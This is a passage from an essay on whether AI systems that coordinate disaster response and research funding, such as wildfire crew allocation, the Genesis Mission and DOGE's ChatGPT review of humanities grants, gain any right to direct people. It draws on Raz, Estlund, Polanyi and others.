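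Falconer (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in wildfire response* that AI now helps to spot and monitor American wildfires through cameras and satellites. Using AI to decide how to divide crews among several fires is still a research problem. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues predict how each fire would develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting, then calculate which deployment would do the most good. Their paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, says that officials still direct the strategy and the action. He gives the example of residents at the end of a road who have no cars and will need help to evacuate, which is information a model won't have unless someone supplies it.

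Fallon's example is a good reason to keep people in charge, but his statement describes who has the final say, not how often officials depart from what the software shows them. Agencies that adopted Boussioux's approach would also need to give it an objective. Crews sent to save the most homes will go to different fires from crews sent to save the most forest, and the choice between these objectives resembles the one between Harbour and Hill.

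AI use is more advanced in public alerts, at least unofficially. Grist, an American environmental news outlet, reports that EM1, which sells AI software to emergency managers, has contracts with about a hundred public agencies and school districts. None of them uses the software to automate extreme-weather alerts. Most emergency agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed are sure many staff use it anyway, often through personal accounts. After Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect chatbot-generated graphic of where high winds threatened the coast.

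Grist also describes a flood alert from a county in New Mexico that misspelled a word and omitted who was sending it, where the water was rising and who had to leave. EM1's model rewrote it clearly in seconds but left blanks for the location and the evacuation area. Better wording helps people act on an order, but the governmental decision is which streets the order covers, and an official still has to make it. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, would similarly let a chatbot draft an alert but wants to control whether it goes out.

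The line is less secure than it looks when the official is inexperienced or in a hurry. The Alabama manager had the final say over his graphic and published it anyway. The line is already being contested in court in Syracuse, New York, where a public employees' union has sued the local government for using AI to answer non-emergency 911 calls. Sorting calls takes judgment, because a caller who plays down a stroke can end up in the non-emergency queue, and whoever answers has to notice that it is an emergency.

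Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, proposes using AI to advise elected officials, who often take over big decisions in a health emergency without training in public health. She wants human experts to check flagged outputs at key points. The article doesn't report a tested system.

### Rescuing people and coordinating rescuers

It may seem strange to require official authorization for software that mostly advises and is meant to save lives. After a recent disaster in Nepal, a private drone operator, Manish Maharjan, used thermal cameras to look for people under the debris and guided rescue teams to them, according to The Indian Express. Niraj Bhushal, an engineer at the finance ministry, built an AI tool that matched crowdsourced reports of missing people with official lists of the dead and injured. It would have been unreasonable to make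 either of them wait for authorization.

The rescuer's argument generalises from such cases. Anyone may help a person in grave danger, and someone who can do it without much sacrifice usually must. Nobody needs political permission to do what is already morally allowed or required. A better tool doesn't change this, so a person who saves lives with a drone or a ranking program needs no more authority than one who uses a shovel. The argument even covers some choices about whom to save, such as the lone captain's choice of a roof in the flooded valley.

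The comparison with a lone rescuer begins to fail when there are many rescuers. Suppose five volunteer crews arrive at five collapsed buildings and each picks a building at random. On average they will reach 3.4 of the five, because some crews will pick the same building. If they all follow one list that assigns each crew a different building, they reach all five. If four follow the list and the fifth picks at random, the average is 4.2. The list is useful because crews follow it, so unlike a lone rescuer, a coordinator needs other people's compliance.

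A defender of the rescuer's argument can reply that compliance doesn't require authority, because sensible crews will follow any reasonable list in order to save people, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. This is right as long as there are enough crews and none of them minds which building it gets. Now suppose there are eight buildings and still five crews, so three buildings have to wait, and a crew leader's sister is in one of the three. By the rescuer's own principle, the crew leader may dig for her sister. The coordinator assigns her to another building and may ask the police to keep her off the rubble. It is claiming a right to stop other people from rescuing, which a permission to rescue doesn't include.

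The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman has tried to derive such a right from the duty to rescue. In *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy* (1996), he argues that a state may coerce people when this is necessary to save others from great danger and the burden on those it coerces is reasonable. In the case of the eight buildings, this is a fairly good reason to make somebody's list binding, but not a reason to choose any particular list. The civil-protection office, a charity and a software company could each save more people than an uncoordinated crowd would, and whichever arrives first is necessary only until the others arrive.

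This distinction suggests how to classify coordinating systems. Maharjan's drones and a company's damage map are like the rescuer as long as the teams can ignore them. Novissi is like the coordinator, because it divided public money among people with competing claims, and a person it turned down couldn't get her share by trying harder. A program that ranks the eight buildings becomes like the coordinator when an official orders the crews to follow it.

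### Who declares an emergency, and who ends it

Governments often settle who has authority in a crisis by declaring an emergency. In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino compare how constitutions have handled emergencies. Their classical model is the Roman dictatorship. When the Senate judged that there was an emergency, a consul named someone else as dictator, who could set aside ordinary legal protections but had to step down within six months. His job was to restore the existing order, not to replace it. Those who recognised the emergency therefore did not hold the extra power themselves. Modern democracies more often pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers, which legislatures and courts then supervise. The danger is that temporary measures become permanent law.

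Campbell notes that the governor of any American state can declare an emergency and then reallocate funds or suspend laws and regulations that hinder the response. The Romans separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to act under it. In many states the legislature can end the emergency, which restores some of that separation.

A software supplier's settings could influence when an emergency begins, how emergency powers are used and when the emergency ends, even if the governor signs everything. Suppose a state's flood program issues a warning whenever it predicts losses of more than $50 million, and the governor always declares an emergency in response. A program from the same supplier then ranks the counties for aid, and the emergency lasts until the warning stops. If an engineer recalibrates the model so that all predicted losses rise by a quarter, a flood that used to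 count as $42 million becomes an emergency without any debate about whether it should.

Separating these roles need not delay an urgent rescue, because an official can act at once and have someone else confirm the emergency within hours. The EU takes roughly this approach in letting civil-protection authorities start using an unapproved system when lives are in danger.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Lazar (a different author from the Lazar whose definition of governing appears in earlier sections) argues that the principles of ordinary times still apply in a crisis, and she objects to treating emergencies as exceptions to normal life. Safety and order temporarily weigh more heavily, but other values still count, and leaders remain answerable for what they do. On this view, a dispatcher who has no time to explain a ranking during an emergency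 still owes an explanation afterward.

Her account fits recurring disasters better than the Roman model does. The United States recorded 77,850 wildfires in 2025, and its fire officials routinely run short of crews in bad seasons. People can foresee these shortages every spring, so they hardly count as exceptions. Whoever ranks the fires needs the same kind of authority as any other public official, and there is time in winter to debate the ranking's objective.

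Her account is weaker on when the extra power should end, because if emergencies shade into ordinary life, there is no clear moment to stop. A fixed end date is crude, but anyone can check whether it has passed. Suppose a ministry switches its aid program to an emergency ranking that puts one region first. If the ranking stays until the minister cancels it, it can easily outlast the crisis, because officials and journalists move on. If it lapses after 14 days unless parliament renews it, it ends even if nobody is paying attention. New York's fire company closures began as savings in a budget crisis and had no end date. Neighbourhoods had to fight to get their fire companies back, and according to Wallace and Wallace, those that succeeded were often white or integrated middle-class areas.

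## AI in the coordination of research: money, priorities and laboratories

Research funders also ration scarce resources, but they usually have months to do it, so they can't use an emergency as an excuse for not explaining a decision. Coordinating research involves four separate acts. The first is setting priorities, such as putting fusion energy ahead of soil science. The second is allocating money and computing time among the teams that want them. The third is assigning experiments, which in an automated laboratory means choosing the sample that a robot tests next. The fourth is certifying results, so that people who can't check them can still rely on them.

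These acts govern different people. Allocation mainly governs researchers, because it makes a binding division of something they all want, which Easton treats as the mark of politics. Setting priorities also affects the wider public, since patients wait longer for a treatment if nobody funds work on their disease. Assigning experiments governs no one when a team is choosing among its own samples, but in a shared laboratory it decides whose work gets done. Certification can matter to few people besides astronomers, as with the age of a star, or to everyone who lives near a reactor, as with a finding that one of its parts won't crack.

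### Planned science and the republic of science

The physicist J. D. Bernal made the classic case for planning science in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought British science was underfunded, badly organised and wasteful, and that too much of it served profit and preparation for war. He admired Soviet planning and wanted scientists to organise research around human needs such as food and health, with far more public money. He knew that nobody can schedule a discovery, so he wanted flexible plans that left room for basic research.

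The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi replied most fully in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He imagined several people assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. They achieve little if each takes some of the pieces away to work on alone, but if they work in sight of one another, each can watch for openings that the others create. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment. He argued that a director would destroy it because the helpers would stop using their initiative, and the group could then do no more than the director could think of. He also recalled that neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a practical use of relativity when asked on a radio programme in January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

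Polanyi thought science needed standards. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge work close to her own, and these areas of competence overlap. Chemists check physical chemists, who check physicists, and so on, which keeps standards roughly equal across fields without a central authority. On this view, a funder should follow scientific opinion and move money to the fields where it will achieve most.

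Central direction seems to work better for developing a known principle than for finding a new one. The Manhattan Project seems to support Bernal's case for planning science, since central direction produced a bomb in a few years, but the project relied on nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin had discovered while looking for something else. Distinguishing between these two aims narrows the dispute considerably.

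Software could serve either side. A shared database resembles Polanyi's table, because everyone can see the pieces that others have fitted. A model that advises every laboratory is riskier. Suppose ten laboratories each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. If all ten follow the same model's advice and try the same approach, the chance of success is only 20 per cent. Those who share Bernal's view can answer that independent scientists also crowd into fashionable topics, and that a planner could instruct the model to spread them out. That would help only if the planner knew which approaches were really different.

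Bernal and Polanyi gave the public little role in choosing what scientists should work on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives it a larger one in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), though only in an idealised form. He calls science well ordered when its agenda matches what citizens with different outlooks would agree on after ideal deliberation. They would first learn from experts what each line of research might achieve, then revise their preferences in light of one another's needs. They would also decide which methods are morally acceptable and how to use the results. Kitcher doesn't propose an actual vote, because he thinks one based on uninformed preferences would neglect research whose value most people haven't had a chance to learn about.

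Since the deliberation is hypothetical, a minister can always claim its participants would have endorsed her list. The ideal is more useful for finding faults in such a list. If a disease kills many poor people and gets almost no research, it is hard to believe that well-informed citizens who took those people's needs seriously would have chosen that.

### Who sets the Genesis Mission's priorities

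The United States began a large experiment in coordinating research on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of a computing platform for AI-assisted science and gives the president's science adviser general leadership across agencies.

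The order gave the Secretary, Chris Wright, 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. The Secretary updates it every year, partly to match the administration's research priorities. No step requires public consultation or a vote in Congress, so the only way to tell whether the list is well ordered in Kitcher's sense is to assess the challenges on it.

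Scientists probably had more influence than this procedure suggests. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the 26 challenges came largely from existing projects at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The institute, which broadly supports the mission, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. Because advances such as CRISPR gene editing grew partly out of small, early investments, it also wants the department to keep funding small, early ideas from outside the challenges, a position Polanyi would have agreed with.

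The order provided no money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can't create funding or legal authority, and that this one directs only the Department of Energy to take specific actions. More than 15 other agencies had still promised awards, data or facilities by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

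### Who gets the money and the computers

The department chose its first 278 projects that month. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6 per cent succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department attributes the selection to a "rigorous merit review process" and does not mention using software in it. It can still withdraw a selection for any reason while it negotiates the award.

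Any funder that received 5,000 proposals would be tempted to automate their review. If three reviewers each spent two hours on every proposal, they would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's full-time work. A model that rejected the weaker half before anyone read it would save half that time, but it would also make 2,500 of the funder's decisions.

A second round followed on 8 October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger "Phase II" projects that share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. By the department's count, this brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

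Successful teams also get access to the platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a single login for every partner institution and a gateway where users pick an AI model, generate a key and start work without buying anything. They can also use simulation agents, laboratory datasets and their own tools. The software checks users' identities, but officials decide who gets access, because the order makes the Secretary responsible for vetting. The choice of which fields the platform serves will affect more researchers than any setting in the gateway. When the order came out, Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that it left open whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national-security fields.

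### Laboratories that choose their next experiment

AI systems operate most autonomously in the laboratory. The order envisions AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows. It also directed the Secretary to review which federal laboratories could run AI-directed experiments with robots. According to the Institute for Progress, Lawrence Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge are pioneers of autonomous laboratories for materials science.

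Such a laboratory works in a loop. A model predicts how each untested sample will perform, a rule picks one, a robot tests it, and the result updates the model. A common rule adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted result} + \kappa \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much weight the laboratory gives to testing samples it knows little about. A sample's score is its predicted yield plus $\kappa$ times the uncertainty, and the robot tests the sample with the highest score. Suppose one catalyst has a predicted yield of 60 with an uncertainty of 5, and another has a predicted yield of 50 with an uncertainty of 20. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the scores are 62.5 and 60, and the robot tests the first catalyst. If $\kappa$ is 1, they are 65 and 70, and it tests the second. Choosing $\kappa$ is a matter of research strategy when one team owns both catalysts,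 but when they belong to rival teams that share the only suitable robot, whoever sets $\kappa$ decides which team gets its data this month.

The October projects differ in how much they leave to software. At Oak Ridge, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, language models trained on chemistry will propose molecules that bind rare-earth metals, and scientists will test the proposals with experiments and neutron measurements. In a fusion project, fast models will help operators plan the next pulse. A project led by Lawrence Berkeley goes further and would build a shared platform to run particle accelerators autonomously. Another project, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), will build an assistant to tune a rare-isotope separator, which is meant to free hundreds of research hours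 a year. Someone will have to decide which teams get those hours, and that decision affects people in a way that tuning the separator does not.

| Act | What people decide in the Genesis Mission | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Wright and Kratsios choose the challenges, and Congress controls the budget | No announced role |
| Allocating money | The department selects projects after merit review | No announced role |
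| Allocating computing | Officials decide who may use the platform | Checks logins and issues keys |
| Assigning experiments | Teams choose their questions and set the software's objectives | Proposes samples and, in planned projects, runs the machines |
| Certifying results | Scientists test predictions and publish their findings | Agents may evaluate results |

AI mostly works inside projects that people have already chosen. It could gain influence indirectly if officials came to favour the questions it handles well. As the Institute for Progress notes, some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI-led discovery requires, and they could lose support for that reason alone.

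### The reports of diverted research funds

This worry is behind a dispute over the mission's budget. In November 2026, Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

"Diverting" money to AI can mean spending funds that Congress had assigned to something else, which may be unlawful, or spending more of a programme's ordinary budget on AI and less on other work, which is usually lawful. The public evidence supports only the second charge. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money for the mission's early awards came from the department's regular appropriations or the laboratories' own research funds, with some from a 2025 law that provided $150 million for civilian AI research. Lockwood, whose online notes track the mission's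 supercomputers, likewise calls the mission a redirection of the department's resources.

Funding for other research was shrinking at the same time. The Energy Sciences Coalition told Congress, in a letter published by the Association of American Universities, that the Office of Science's core research funding had fallen by 8.4 per cent over two years. The American Institute of Physics reports that for fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting basic energy sciences by 20 per cent and high-energy and nuclear physics by 9 per cent each, with most of the cuts in research. These figures do not prove that the Genesis Mission caused the cuts, because an administration that wanted a smaller science budget might have made them anyway.

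A lawful shift in funding still sets a priority. Suppose a materials programme spends $100 million on 200 equal projects and then reserves $20 million of it for projects that use AI. Forty projects that don't use AI lose their funding. People rather than software made that choice, and Congress may never have voted on it.

Congress does control the Genesis Mission's total funding. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for mission-related work. This is a democratic check on how much the mission can spend, but a weaker check on which research it displaces.

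### A chatbot and the humanities grants

In the Genesis Mission, people choose the projects and software helps carry them out. Officials had earlier used software to help end projects. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports scholars, museums and libraries. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) records in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the grants were worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, directed the cancellations.

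The lawsuit's testimony and documents make this decision unusually easy to trace. Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, he told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that he didn't define DEI for the chatbot and testified that he didn't know how it understood the term.

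The descriptions came from a spreadsheet. DOGE staff acknowledged that they hadn't examined any of the applications, according to CBS News. Fox copied the chatbot's explanations into the final spreadsheets, where they appeared alongside recommendations from the NEH's own staff, according to the opinion quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*.

The words "at all" mattered a great deal. Suppose a hypothetical agency has 1,000 grants, of which 40 mainly concern diversity programmes and 300 others touch on race, religion or gender. Asking whether each grant *mainly* concerns DEI might flag 40, while asking whether it relates to DEI *at all* might flag 340. The person who chooses the wording therefore decides what happens to the other 300. In the real case, ChatGPT flagged an anthology of Holocaust stories by Soviet Jewish writers.

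Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that he didn't think the anthology was about DEI, but DOGE overruled him and put his signature on the cancellation letters. McMahon found that DOGE, not McDonald or anyone else at the NEH, had carried out the terminations, and that no statute gave it the power to do so. People without McDonald's legal authority prevailed over his disagreement, whereas the usual worry about automated advice is that the official in charge will defer to it.

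The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that McMahon rejected this and called the chatbot "the Government's chosen instrument". She was right, because Fox picked the program, the question and the descriptions, and DOGE decided what to do with the answers. If a government could blame the program, it would have a reason to leave its key terms undefined.

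McMahon held that DOGE had no authority over the grants, and that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints and also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The chatbot was not the main problem, because DOGE would still have lacked authority if its staff had read the grants carefully themselves, and an NEH chairman who cancelled grants because of their viewpoint would still have violated the First Amendment. The chatbot's answers also cannot account for every cancellation. The plaintiffs' brief, the American Historical Association's *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026), challenges the termination of "DEI" grants and of grants from the Biden years under separate headings.

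Officials can do much the same without AI. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes a May 2025 message in which a DOGE affiliate wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants to end. Kratsios had told Congress that the White House wasn't involved in choosing which proposals the foundation funded. A spokesperson later said Kratsios had been speaking for his own office.

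McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. ChatGPT had only classified grants and supplied reasons, while the planned accelerator platform is supposed to run machines by itself. ChatGPT's answers still had far more political effect, because people used them to decide who would lose public money.

### Whether coordinating research coerces anyone

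Someone who accepts all of this could still deny that funding research is governing, and say that the state is just a large customer for science. No one has to apply to the Genesis Mission, and a scientist who ignores its challenges can keep her job and study whatever she likes with other money. Nobody is entitled to a grant, and funders have to turn most applicants away. A private foundation may spend its whole budget on butterfly research without governing entomologists.

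*Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January that he could not renew a federal grant because the programme was ending. He then applied to the Genesis Mission and won funding. He called himself fortunate because his laboratory was already developing AI for designing genomes. A colleague whose research had no use for AI could have lost the same programme and had nothing to propose to the new one. A funder can change what scientists study by closing one programme and opening another, without coercing or threatening anyone.

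The comparison with a foundation fails because the money is public. The state takes it by law from taxpayers, including those who dislike the research, and owes them reasons that the butterfly foundation doesn't owe anyone. The NEH case shows that American law already recognises part of this difference. A foundation could drop an anthology because it disliked the theme, but the government could not cancel grants because of their viewpoint, even though the scholars had no right to win them.

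Control over facilities that have no substitute is a stronger reason to think that coordinating research can be a way of governing. A historian who loses a grant may still finish her book, though more slowly, but a physicist who can't get time on an accelerator can't run the experiment on her own. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* describes the department's facilities as "unique" and open-access. According to the Energy Sciences Coalition, there are 28 of them, with enough money for only 88 per cent of their operations. Suppose 100 teams want time on one instrument and 60 get it. If 30 of the other 40 can use a similar instrument abroad, the allocation delays their research, but it prevents the remaining ten from doing theirs.

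None of these ten has been coerced, so a defender of the objection is right on that point. Weber's test would exclude nearly all research funding for the same reason. But the ten depend on the facility and have to follow its rules, so they have a claim to published criteria, a reason for the refusal and some way to contest it. The teams that went abroad have a weaker claim to the same things. Refusing access to an AI model that anyone can get elsewhere needs much less justification than refusing access to a beamline that exists in only one place.

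AI-coordinated research affects the wider public most when its results are used outside the laboratory. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued in the journal *Science* that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to scrutiny. This demanding standard for certification matters more when the same model proposes a material and evaluates the test, because one mistaken assumption could affect both steps. The Institute for Progress notes that some of the mission's challenges also call for AI to speed up permitting. If a model ranks reactor designs for a research grant, a bad ranking mainly harms the applicants, but if officials use the model's safety estimates to license a reactor, they also decide what risk the neighbours, who are not applicants,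 will bear.

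## Does deciding better give a right to decide?

People who want software to coordinate rescue or research usually argue that it would make fewer mistakes. If a system does, officials have an obvious reason to use it, but making fewer mistakes may not give anyone a right to direct other people.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz made the best-known case that better decisions can justify authority. His service conception treats authority as a service to the people subject to it. According to his dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to those people. Rescue crews already have a reason to save as many people as they can, so a dispatcher should base orders on that reason rather than on where the television cameras are.

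Under Raz's test for authority, the normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you would probably do better at acting on the reasons you already have by treating her directives as binding than by weighing those reasons yourself. According to his pre-emption thesis, her directives replace the reasons they already reflect, rather than being weighed alongside them. For example, if a dispatcher has already allowed for a blocked road, a crew leader who weighs the road against the order counts it twice.

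Raz added an independence condition, because sometimes it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would choose himself. A model might likewise predict which of two sites for a rebuilt village would make its residents happier, but the residents could still reasonably insist on choosing. Someone trapped under a building has no such interest in rescue crews choosing their own route, so the condition limits authority over rebuilding much more than authority over rescue.

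### A record of 100 decisions

Suppose an inquiry has established the right answer for 100 past decisions about where to send a rescue crew. The officials chose correctly in 80, and a system would have chosen correctly in 90. Officials who follow the system only when they agree with it will still be right in 80, because when they disagree they do what they would have done anyway. To be right in 90, they have to follow it even when they think it is wrong. This is why Raz thinks it can be rational to let a directive replace one's own judgement.

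Now suppose 20 of the cases were in remote villages, where satellite images are poor and the officials know the roads:

| Who decides | Right in 80 ordinary cases | Right in 20 remote cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| The system | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| The system in ordinary cases, officials in remote ones | 78 | 17 | 95 |

Under Raz's test, an authority binds only the people who would do better by following it, and only in the matters where they would. Officials therefore shouldn't defer to the system in remote villages, where they do better without it. A veteran dispatcher who gets 79 of the 80 ordinary cases right has no reason to defer even in those cases. The system's higher total, 90 against 80, supports only a limited authority that excludes the remote villages. For the same reason, Raz doubted that any state has authority as wide as states claim.

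Someone has to draw that line, and 20 cases are little evidence for where it belongs. If officials and the system were equally good in remote places, officials would still lead by five or more cases through luck between one time in 32 and one time in nine, depending on how often both erred in the same cases. An office that sorts its record by district, weekday and type of building will eventually find a category in which its officials did well by chance. It should have an explanation for the difference, such as the poor satellite images, before it divides authority on that basis.

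Critics of pre-emption say it can't be rational to ignore the facts of the case in front of you. Raz answered that people should look out for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the directive. The example supports him. The system makes only two mistakes in the 80 ordinary cases, so officials who override it in ten of them will replace at least eight right answers with wrong ones and get at most 72 right. An official can improve on the system's 78 if she overrides it only when it sends a crew over a bridge she knows has collapsed.

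Officials also need to know how good the system is. Kirby's *The Service Conception* asks whether Raz's theory requires people to believe reliably that an authority meets his conditions. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* holds that the theory requires people to be able to know this, and criticises it for that reason. If there is such a requirement, a company that hides its program's record from dispatchers has no authority over them, however good the program is.

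### From better results to a right to rule

The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further than Raz. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that people have a right to political power only to the extent that their having it produces the best consequences. He supports democracy because he expects it to produce good results, not because he thinks everyone has a basic right to vote. This view is very persuasive in an emergency. If the system would save ten more people in every hundred, anyone who refuses to use it has to explain to the families of those who die why it mattered more who made the decision.

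Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for it: political questions have true answers, only a small group knows them, and those who know them should rule. Defenders of democracy have often denied that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done but denies that they should therefore rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

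Estlund used this argument against the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists or college graduates to have more political power. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund says the inference needs a further premise connecting expertise with authority. He doubts that all reasonable citizens could accept any such premise, since some could reasonably suspect, for example, that graduates share biases their education hasn't removed. Caplan replied that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and added that his question can have a good answer. But he thinks expert rule differs from majority rule because it permanently places some people under the rule of certain others, whereas the members of a majority change from vote to vote. Landa and Pevnick (2019) object that even if this is a good defence of direct democracy, it doesn't automatically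 apply to representative democracy.

In a reply that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan defends epistocracy without claiming that experts have a right to rule. He argues that incompetent people have no right to rule others, much as a defendant shouldn't have to accept an incompetent jury. This avoids Estlund's objection, but it gives less support to putting software in charge. Officials who are right in 80 of 100 hard cases are hardly incompetent, and removing incompetent officials doesn't determine who should replace them.

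Estlund's question is especially hard to answer when several systems compete. Suppose one company's program is right in 90 cases and another's in 91. It would be strange if the second company gained the right to run the city's dispatch, then lost it when the first released a more accurate version. The city has a reason to use the better program, but it still has the right to decide whether to switch.

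In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion using Raz's own account of authority. People gain from obeying an expert only if they can identify and follow her directives more reliably than they can act on the reasons themselves. In a society with many outlooks, different citizens may have reason to trust different experts, and then no expert has general authority over them all.

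Other critics object to Raz's test itself. Himma (2007) rejects it in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, and Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that it misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a client who would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions but isn't accountable to the adviser if she ignores them. Raz could reply that nobody has to pursue wealth, but a rescue crew can't so easily say that about saving lives.

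Thomas Christiano's example is harder for Raz to answer. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would do the job worse than any other candidate and so slow production. George acts best on his own reasons by doing as the Nazis direct, so they seem to pass Raz's test, although they plainly have no authority over him. Raz separated a power to impose duties from a right to rule, but it sounds wrong to say that the Nazis have even the weaker of these, a power to impose duties on George. Nathan Adams therefore adds that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others.

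Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, argues that obeying a binding command transfers responsibility from the subordinate to the superior. A crew leader who follows her dispatcher's order can therefore say that the dispatcher must answer for it. But if the dispatcher was only passing on a program's output, no superior takes on that responsibility unless the dispatcher's office accepts it. The program's good record can still oblige the office to use it, because officials who already have authority on other grounds may be acting wrongly if they let people die by ignoring a better method.

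### Right by what standard, and in which crisis

The totals of 80 and 90 depend on what the inquiry counted as right. Suppose that in ten of the 100 cases the system chose the site with the most people, while officials chose the people who had waited longest. The inquiry scored these cases by number of people. If it had scored them by waiting time, the system would have been right in 80 cases and the officials in 90. Without the ten disputed cases, each is right in 80 of the remaining 90, so the system's advantage came entirely from the choice of objective. Arneson's argument requires the system to do better in cases where people agree on the aim. Greece's border program, Eva, is closer to such a case, since almost everyone wanted to find infected travellers.

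A record also depends on the mix of cases in it. Suppose the next earthquake hits the mountains, so that 60 of every 100 cases are remote instead of 20. If everyone's accuracy in each kind of case stays the same, the system will get 75 right and the officials 82 or 83. The officials do better than the system once more than about 43 cases in 100 are remote. Dividing the cases between them as before still does better than either alone, getting 90 right.

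In a new kind of crisis, accuracy within each category can also change. Togo's phone-based method for finding poor people became less precise as its model and data aged, and an earthquake can change a city overnight. Officials' experience becomes outdated too, so accuracy in quieter years is not a safe guide for either the system or the officials. Officials who have followed a program for years may also have lost the skill that made them better in remote villages, so an office that wants to maintain the division has to keep them in practice.

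### Whether a coordination problem changes the answer

Raz considered the ability to secure coordination a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. Coordination changes what a decision-maker has to be good at. In the earlier example, five crews reached all five collapsed buildings by following one list. If three of them follow that list and two follow an unrelated one, they reach 3.8 buildings on average. The less popular list may be equally good, but the crews would reach more buildings if they all used the same one, so each has a reason to follow whichever list the others are using.

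A coordinator therefore only needs to be reasonably competent and salient, which means that everyone notices it and expects the others to follow it. A public office is salient because of its title, but a company may be too if most volunteers have its app. On the night of a flood, that company might pass Raz's test even if no official chose it.

The resulting reason to comply is real, but it lasts only as long as other people comply. If the civil-protection office publishes its own list and the crews switch to it, they no longer have a reason to follow the company's list. They also haven't wronged the company by dropping its list, as they might have if it had a right to direct them. Reasons to obey can also arise where nobody has authority. Estlund imagines a dictator whose government responds with violence if people ignore his child's orders. People have an excellent reason to obey the child,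 but the child has no right to command them. A company that withheld its boats from neighbourhoods whose volunteers ignored its list would give those volunteers much the same kind of reason to follow it.

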